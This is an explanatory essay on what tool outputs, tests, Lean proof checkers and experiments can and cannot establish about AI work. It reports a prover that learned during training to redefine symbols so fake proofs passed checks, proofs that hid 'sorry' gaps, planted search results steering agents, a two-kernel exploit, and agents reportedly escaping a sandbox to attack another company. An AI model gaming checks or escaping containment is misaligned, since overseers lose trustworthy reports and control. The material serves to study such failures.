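| Starting program | 40 | 46 |
| Eighth revision, without feedback | 30 | 58 |
| First revision that Arbiter accepted, or else the eighth | 54 | 67 |

Revising without Arbiter made Qwen's programs worse and GPT-OSS's better, and both models did best with Arbiter. Part of Arbiter's benefit came from signaling when to stop revising. If the contest's official judge picks the best revision instead, Arbiter's advantage shrinks from 24 points to 6 for Qwen but hardly changes for GPT-OSS. Arbiter also used extra computing power, which the comparison doesn't correct for.

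Running code helped much less in a study of ordinary software bugs. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects. Each agent tried every bug under five sets of rules, ranging from no running of the project's code to unlimited running. The two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, fixed on average only 1.25 percentage points more bugs when they could run code freely, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents sometimes managed to run tests despite the ban, but when the researchers enforced it more strictly for Claude Code, it still fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67, and used less than half as many tokens.

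One hundred bugs per comparison is too few to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points from running code. The fixes are also public, so the agents may have remembered something about them, although they rarely wrote identical fixes for the same bug with and without running code.

The most likely reason the benefit was small is that the agents chose their own tests. Among the commercial agents' failed fixes, 81 to 100% had passed the checks that the agent ran. If an agent misunderstands a bug report, its fix and its test can easily share the misunderstanding, so running the test won't reveal the mistake. Arbiter, by contrast, did not write any of the programs it tried to break, and its training rewarded it for breaking them.

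### What different tools' results depend on

A tool result can break a tie only if it would have been different had the other claim been true. Suppose an event organizer asks a chatbot whether a hall has enough chairs for 12 rows of 14 guests. The chatbot uses three tools:

| Tool | Result | What the result depends on | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or interpreter | 12 × 14 = 168 | Arithmetic and the numbers the model entered | The plan may have 13 rows |
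| The hall's inventory database | 180 chairs | What an employee last recorded | Some chairs may have broken since |
| Web search | A page that gives the capacity as 200 | What somebody wrote and published | The page may be old, or may count standing guests |

If a chatbot is unsure whether 12 × 14 is 168 or 178, a calculator will show that it's 168, but it can't correct a chatbot that enters the wrong numbers.

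The database is harder to classify. If 20 chairs broke yesterday and nobody updated the record, it would still show 180 when only 160 were usable. But the database does settle questions about the record, and sometimes the record is most of what people want to know. An airline's database, for example, largely determines whether a passenger has a reservation.

Web search is the tool least able to settle conflicting claims, since it mostly returns more text. A page with last week's chair count would help if the chatbot had some reason to trust it, but otherwise someone should count the chairs.

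### What a passing test leaves open

Running code gives an exact answer about one input. People usually want to know whether a program works on all of them. Here is a short Python function that is supposed to tell whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function returns `True` for every year divisible by 4 and `False` otherwise. It passes a test suite that checks that 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 2023 is not. But it also returns `True` for 1900, which was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

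If a program is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen tests all miss the error is

$$P(\text{all pass}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.75%. A hundred random tests would miss the error 47% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 400 tests. A programmer who knows the rule about centuries would find it with a single test of the year 1900, but one who doesn't would probably write both the faulty function and the three tests it passes.

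A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, provided that the test is right. Deng and colleagues point out that an input that breaks a program proves the program is faulty, but failing to find such an input doesn't prove it is correct. Even after training, Arbiter found a working counterexample for only 63% of the faulty programs it examined. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also fixes the problem.

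### How much of the accepted work is good

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how far code that passes tests falls short of what software projects want. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes proposed by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing which changes came from AI.

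The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests check how the program behaves, while maintainers also care whether they can read and maintain the code, so much of the shortfall comes from requirements the tests don't cover. The agents couldn't respond to review comments, as human contributors can, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

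*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a way to find which changes are wrong. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates tests on which the AI's change and the accepted human change behave differently. A person then decides whether the difference is an error, since two programs can differ without either being wrong. If the tests that expose real errors are added to the benchmark, later users can catch those errors too. Gaps in the tests matter even more in training, where a model can learn to exploit them.

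### When the tool is wrong

A good tool result is useful only if the model acts on it properly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts that met exact requirements, such as a word count or a list of required words. After each attempt, a program reported every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for a tiny open model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best current models can follow exact feedback about simple requirements almost perfectly, but many small ones can't.

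Following feedback is a weakness when the feedback is false. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) tested five small open models, which first answered factual questions from memory and then saw a tool result that the researchers had made right or wrong. When their own answer was wrong and the tool result was right, the four models trained to follow instructions adopted the result 86 to 93% of the time. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer only 6.5 to 17% of the time.

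In practice, such deference may be reasonable. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time, a model's memory is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the tool are

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.40}{0.01 \times 0.60} = 66$$

Always following the tool would rarely make a model's answers worse. It is more worrying that none of 120 responses repeating a wrong tool result mentioned that the model had given a different answer before, so a user would have had no reason to check. Warning the models that the tool might be unreliable helped them keep correct answers, but it also made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow correct tool results 7 points less often. Additional training made one model better at both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

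Another problem with tools that return text from the web is that outsiders can write that text. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and put false material recommending a particular product or service into their search results. The share of answers that endorsed the recommendation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models were more likely to endorse it when seemingly separate sources agreed, but not when the same source was repeated. Giving weight to agreement would be sensible if the sources were independent, but one person can publish several websites, just as one server can control many sensors.

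Other tests have found much higher rates. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called SafeSearch, in which a single unreliable website among real results misled the most vulnerable system 90.5% of the time. Falsehoods that were hard to verify were the most dangerous, and for those the model has little besides text to go on.

Skepticism can also lead a model to reject something genuine. In a small additional test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised against OpenClaw, a real software framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything.

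### When the model rejects a true result

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, but the model dismissed them as AI-generated fakes. He then noticed that its search tool was off. Once the model could search for itself, it accepted the date and apologized.

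The evidence Gemini had rejected came from a user, not a tool. A user can forge a news article, so Gemini's doubt was not absurd, although the model also described signs of forgery in genuine images. Similar doubts appeared even when the search tool was on. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning that describe true search results as satire, simulation or part of a test. The model still nearly always gave a reasonable answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model also treated the correct date in its own instructions as fiction.

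A model can also turn a correct computed result into a wrong answer. In *VisualCoding* (2026), programs read information from images, and a model then wrote the final answer. Across 268 cases, the model changed 10 correct readings into wrong answers and corrected 4 wrong ones, so copying the program's output would have been slightly more accurate.

These errors are possible because a tool result usually reaches a language model as more text. A sandbox's output, a forged article and a sentence in a novel can all contain the same words, and the model has to infer from context where they came from. An overseer with access to the system's logs can see which program ran and what it returned, and can also catch a model that reports running code when it never did.

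### Which questions a tool can settle

A tool settles a question when the question is about the output itself, such as what a program returns for one input on one machine, or what a database currently contains. It can also refute a general claim, as when a single run with the year 1900 shows that `is_leap` is wrong. But a passing test suite only raises the odds that a bug is fixed, as an inventory record only raises the odds that the chairs it lists are there.

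Tests can establish a general claim if they cover every case. A computer can check `is_leap` against a reliable calendar for every year from 1600 to 2399 in a fraction of a second, which settles whether the function is correct for those years. Most programs have many more possible inputs. A function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. To show that the function is correct for every pair, someone has to reason about the code itself, for instance by writing a formal proof.

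## What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof can show in a few lines that an addition function is correct for every pair of 64-bit numbers, because it reasons about the numbers without listing them. Proofs can contain mistakes that human readers miss. A proof assistant is a program that reduces this risk by checking every step.

AI systems now write such proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, about 45% of which came with code for Lean, the proof assistant that also checked AlphaProof's work. OpenAI later retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask before believing that such code shows a theorem is correct: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the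 code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for any propositions `p` and `q`, a proof `h` of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The part after `:=` is the proof term, an expression that builds the proof of "q and p" from `h`. Here `h.1` is the part of `h` that proves `p`, `h.2` is the part that proves `q`, and the brackets combine them in reverse order.

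The kernel works out what the proof term proves and compares this with the statement. If someone wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, Lean would reject it, because `h.1` is a proof of `p` and the statement requires a proof of `q` in that position.

Proof terms for hard theorems can be enormous, so people and AI models usually write tactics, which are short commands that search for a proof term. A faulty tactic should not get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces. This is why people can use an unreliable language model to help write proofs in Lean.

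Reasoning also has to start somewhere. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one to a file.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. The Xena Project post gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. In ordinary notation it is

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

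In Lean, however, $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0 and $n$ is 3, then $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The line still compiles, because a statement can be well formed even if it is false, but a proof of it would not compile.

A mistake that makes a statement weaker is more dangerous. If someone had required $n$ to be a multiple of 4, the result would be true but far easier, since Fermat proved that case, and the kernel would accept the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar mistake with problem 124 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

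For about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who heard only that a paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

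The statements of some theorems take a lot of work to read. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. The blogger says the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a typing error had spoiled the definition of one group, the list would be missing a group that exists, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But a proof can still succeed when an error makes the theorem easier, for example by defining "simple group" too narrowly.

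Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in benchmarks, the collections of formal statements that researchers use to test AI provers. Many errors come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can therefore look like an ordinary formula but mean something else.

Automated checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these warnings, the checks also produced formal evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or an unsound axiom. Some of the other warnings are false alarms. The versions overlap, so the same error can be counted more than once. Half of the 398 warnings concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench.

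Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them. One in ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where $u = y - 2x$. The pair $x = 0$, $y = 1$ solves the equation and gives $u = 1$, so the left side of the formula is $\sqrt{3}$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$. The correct formula swaps $x$ and $u$.

These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. On 20 statements with a confirmed defect, two small provers solved none, because the statements were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected them, one prover solved three and the other solved two. But when they tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet, the scores fell, because some of the original statements had been too easy.

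Translating a proof into formal language can also reveal mistakes in the informal version. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized part of the theory of machine learning in about 30,000 lines of Lean and found assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated.

In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a small website applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove, a mismatch that no kernel can detect.

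### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it builds the proof terms and has the kernel check them. This can require powerful hardware. Anthropic asked the Xena Project blogger to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It is also safer to compile Lean code in a sandbox, because the code can do other things while it compiles, including deleting files.

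When Lean accepts a proof, the editor shows two blue check marks beside the theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these are enough for everyday work, where the only risk is an honest mistake. The manual recommends much stricter checks for proofs it classes as "malicious", including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company produced a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The trick used a flaw in Lean's function for extracting parts of strings, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits found the flaw while reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

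A model trained to produce code that compiles can find such routes without being told to. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan. Training rewarded the model if its code compiled and still contained the target theorem. Around the 80th training step, its success rate jumped. The researchers found that the checks let the model edit the rest of the file, so it could surround the theorem with its own commands and definitions. For instance, a file can redefine a symbol so that the theorem's text stays the same but means something easier to prove.

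The researchers wrote a program that breaks each proof into its grammatical parts and looks for this kind of cheating. They added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80. The table shows how many of 1,024 training problems each model then appeared to solve under increasingly strict checks.

| Checks applied | Model that learned to cheat | Model after the repair |
|---|---|---|
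| The code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The new inspection also finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The cheating model looked much better under the old checks, although it produced far fewer valid proofs. About 71% of its proofs that passed those checks were fake. The repair reduced the cheating but did not end it, since 29% of the repaired model's proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one. The Meituan researchers measured the repair with the same inspection they had added to the reward, so the table would not show any trick that the inspection misses.

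Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from an untrusted source. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the statement but no proof, and the AI system submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and confirms that the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge. It then checks the proof outside the sandbox, where code in the solution can't interfere. The comparison would detect a redefined symbol but not a mistake in the challenge file, so somebody still has to read the statement.

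### Which axioms does the proof use?

If someone adds Fermat's Last Theorem to a file as an axiom and then "proves" it by citing the axiom, the kernel will correctly accept the proof, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals the added axiom by listing every axiom a proof depends on.

Most Lean proofs use up to three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has one. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same. Any other axiom needs an explanation. For example, an axiom with `_native` in its name means the proof relies on the result of running compiled code, so a compiler bug could make the proof wrong.

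The first axiom to look for is `sorryAx`, which Lean inserts when someone writes `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof. Anything follows from this axiom. Many automated tests of provers just search the proof for the word "sorry". In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), Vamshi and Yang report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open model, produced proofs that passed this search but still depended on `sorryAx`. An old version of Lean had a bug in the `apply?` tactic that could leave a gap without the usual warning.

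The benchmark was PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. When the model wrote whole proofs, a check of the axioms removed 4 apparent successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128 attempts. When it used a tree search, which explores several plans for a proof, the check removed 11 and 19, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference to the search. Another small model solved 18 to 36 of the same problems under these conditions, so this many false successes could easily change which prover looks best.

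Even a proof that uses only the standard axioms depends on Lean's logic being consistent, meaning that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, explain that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, so an inconsistency in Lean's logic is a much smaller worry than a misread statement or a bug.

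### Does a second kernel agree?

The kernel is a program, and a bug in it could let through a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement could then be proved too. Several people have therefore written their own kernels for Lean, in the hope that they won't all have the same bug. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

In July 2026 an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both. The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody had proved or refuted this in nearly a century.

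On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. But the proof was invalid and depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains them in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The bug in Lean's kernel involved nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that none of its fields used, this step dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Supplying an invalid expression made it possible to prove `False`.

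Nanoda did check that place, but it did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted a field from the structure. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel did not check.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers, who posted a fix an hour later. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even against comparator.

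A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied the official kernel's approach to these data types. Checking a proof with both kernels therefore gave no more protection against this attack than checking it with one.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the case to criticize Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). In Isabelle's older approach, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes it, a theorem is a protected object that only a few trusted functions can create, so the program doesn't need to keep the proof. Lean keeps proof terms so that another program can check them later. Paulson thinks they take up a lot of memory for little benefit. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and in this case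 the checker nanoda failed too. He compares keeping proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle derives complicated data types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. This takes a lot of tedious work, but it leaves less code that has to be correct. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had bugs of this sort too.

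De Moura, by contrast, concludes that independent checkers help. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, so the second kernel made an attack harder, provided that users keep both up to date. He also argues that a kernel must be able to reject a bad proof in a separate process, because an attacker could tamper with files or memory before the proof reaches it. Proof terms, he says, make this separation possible. After the Collatz case, an OpenAI system that specializes in computer security found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

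That last result partly answers Paulson, since nanoda rejects things that the official kernel wrongly accepted. But researchers found these bugs by looking for them, not through a second checker catching a false theorem in a mathematician's everyday work. The two sides disagree less about kernel size than they seem to, because Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

Two kernels with unrelated bugs will rarely fail on the same proof written in good faith, but an AI system that searches for flaws can deliberately combine the bugs to get a false proof past both. AI can also help show that a kernel has no such flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Lean began to include con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set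 theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` as long as the set theory is consistent.

Con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler or the runtime (the supporting code that every Lean program needs) has a bug. Lean therefore includes con-ron, a Rust translation with its own proof that it follows the same checking procedure. An error would now have to get through two different compilers and runtimes. Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a kernel bug would hide a mistake in that particular proof only by an unlucky coincidence.

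Anyone can now run all of these kernels on a project with one command. According to de Moura, the current method does not scale to the largest proofs, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

### From a proof to a real system

A theorem about numbers is finished once its proof is right. People also want proofs about programs, machines and AI systems, and they have a good logical reason. Let $R(w)$ mean that the input $w$ breaks a certain program. The claims that the program is unsafe and that it is safe are

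$$\exists w\; R(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall w\; \neg R(w)$$

As with `is_leap`, one bad input settles the first claim, but passed tests can't settle the second if there are infinitely many inputs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove that however good the AI proposing attacks is, a search that always stops after a limited number of attempts will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. They cite a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

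Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs as the basis for trusting advanced AI. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of failure stays below some limit. In its simplest form, the proof has to establish

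$$\forall w \in W:\quad \text{Safe}(\pi, w)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI system's rule for choosing actions, and $W$ is the set of all ways the world could behave according to the model.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater on a chemical tank that must stay below 90°C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute with the heater on, and not at all with it off. The system reads the thermometer every minute and switches the heater off at 80°C or above. The heater stays on only after a reading below 80°C, so a tank that starts below 80°C can never get above 82°C. This argument covers every possible run, however long.

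The objection is that the proof is only about the model of the tank. If residue on the heating element makes the temperature jump by 12 degrees in a minute, the tank can go from 79°C to 91°C. The proof would still be valid, but the actual world would no longer be in $W$. Coopersmith (2026) makes this objection in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, an email to a security mailing list, using the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws through which processors leaked secret data. Proofs about operating systems gave no protection against these flaws because real processors did things that the models of them left out.

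Something similar happened to a program written in Lean. *log who watches the watchers*, a post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. According to a Hacker News discussion (2026), the test uncovered a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, which the proof had assumed to be correct. Another Hacker News comment argues that the proof therefore still holds, and that a second bug was in a parser that nobody had verified. The comment is right about the proof, but the library could still crash.

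Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model only has to include what really happens among the possibilities it allows, so a cautious engineer could allow a rise of 5 degrees a minute and still prove that the tank stays below 85°C. A proof also states its assumptions, so other people can dispute them, whereas a long list of passed tests leaves them unstated. This reply works best for narrow systems whose physics people understand. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to write a world model that is broad enough to include the truth and still precise enough to prove anything useful. A requirement such as "no harm to the user" also lacks the exact definition that "below 90°C" has.

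Ordinary software lies between these cases, and proofs about it are becoming much easier to produce. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, once took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

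| What this result covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every input up to the set size | Larger inputs |
| The test programs | Other programs that use the library |
| Programs that run as a single thread | Programs that run several threads at once |
| Crashes caused by memory errors | Wrong output and other kinds of security hole |

The guarantee also assumes that the chip behaves as specified. The result is valuable even with these limits, because memory errors are among the most common causes of serious security holes, but it would be wrong to call the library "proved secure".

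A proof can't remove that last kind of assumption, though a more detailed model can replace it with others. An engineer could derive the tank's heating rate from the heater's power and the volume of liquid, but would then be assuming those two figures. Eventually someone has to turn on the heater and measure how fast the temperature rises.

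## What an experiment settles

An engineer could try to learn how a heater affects the temperature of a tank by reading an old log. But if operators switched the heater on whenever the tank was cold, the log would show lower temperatures with the heater on than with it off. Someone who knew nothing about heaters might conclude that it cools the tank. Switching the heater on at random times and measuring the temperature afterward would correct the mistake.

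Reading the log is observation, while working the switch is intervention, which means setting something to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Statisticians write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of an outcome $y$ in cases where $x$ happened to occur, and $P(y \mid \text{do}(x))$ for its probability when somebody makes $x$ occur.

### Two explanations for the same records

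Suppose hospital records show that 80% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Perhaps the drug works and raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 80%. Or perhaps it does nothing, and doctors gave it mostly to people who weren't very ill. Say that mild cases recover 90% of the time and severe ones 40%, with or without the drug, and that 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones had mild cases. The recovery rates would then be

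$$\text{treated: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80 \qquad \text{untreated: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50$$

Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and they would fit a million more records of the same kind just as well. In an experiment, a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Doctors can no longer choose to give it mainly to patients with mild cases, so if half of all patients have mild cases, about half of each group will too.

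| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, under either explanation | 80% | 50% |
| Randomized trial, if the drug works | 80% | 50% |
| Randomized trial, if the drug does nothing | 65% | 65% |

The trial has to be large enough for chance differences between the groups to even out. With ten patients in each group, a useless drug would still beat no treatment by 30 percentage points or more about 12% of the time. This would almost never happen with a hundred in each group.

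Better records might also settle the question. If they listed how ill each patient was, a researcher could compare patients who were equally ill. But this works only if the groups differed in no other relevant way. Perhaps treated patients were also richer or had better nurses. Assigning treatment by coin toss balances such differences on average, including those nobody has thought of.

Some experiments are impossible or unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of causing stress in pregnant women to see how it affects the fetus. Researchers can instead try to calculate the effect from observations, but they need a causal graph, a diagram of their assumptions about what influences what. If the diagram leaves out something important, the calculation can give the wrong answer with no sign of an error.

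### What observations leave open

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level concerns what goes with what, the next what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest what would have happened otherwise. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, the answers on a lower level don't determine those on a higher one. In particular, observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. "Almost" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

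Observations can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose half the patients in the hospital records took the drug, and that 40% of all patients took it and recovered, while 25% recovered without it. Nobody knows how the untreated half would have done with the drug, so if everyone took it, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. By the same reasoning, if nobody took it, the rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Based on the records alone, the drug could lower the recovery rate by as much as 35 percentage points or raise it by as much as 65.

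A trial can determine a drug's average effect but not its effect on each person. Suppose 80% of patients recover with the drug and 50% recover without it. The drug could be curing 30% of patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and harming nobody, or it could be curing 50% and preventing another 20% from recovering. Telling these cases apart requires answering a counterfactual question, on the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, and a larger trial of the same design would not answer it.

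The theorem still allows a language model to learn what a drug does from reports of experiments in its training text. If those reports include a good trial, the model can repeat the result. The theorem applies more directly to a model trained only on hospital data. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) proves a related limit for electronic health records, in which patients' physiology can be impossible to separate from the way their hospital cares for them.

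### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

A program that learns to imitate doctors from the hospital records can make a related mistake about its own actions. In the second explanation, a prescription is a clue that the patient's illness is mild, because the doctor examined the patient first. If half of all patients get the drug, 80% of those who get it have a mild illness. If the program prescribes the drug without examining the patient and treats its own prescription like a doctor's, it will conclude that the illness is probably mild. But its choice didn't depend on anything about the patient, so the chance that the illness is mild is still 50%.

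In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model has to choose without this information, it picks a box at random and immediately predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in its training data the opened box always had the prize.

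The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $r$ the result that the model observes afterwards. The mistaken calculation is

$$P(h \mid a, r) \propto P(r \mid h, a)\,P(a \mid h)\,P(h)$$

and the corrected one is

$$P(h \mid \text{do}(a), r) \propto P(r \mid h, a)\,P(h)$$

The corrected version leaves out $P(a \mid h)$, the probability that an expert who knew $h$ would have chosen this action. The model then learns from what followed its action, but not from having chosen it.

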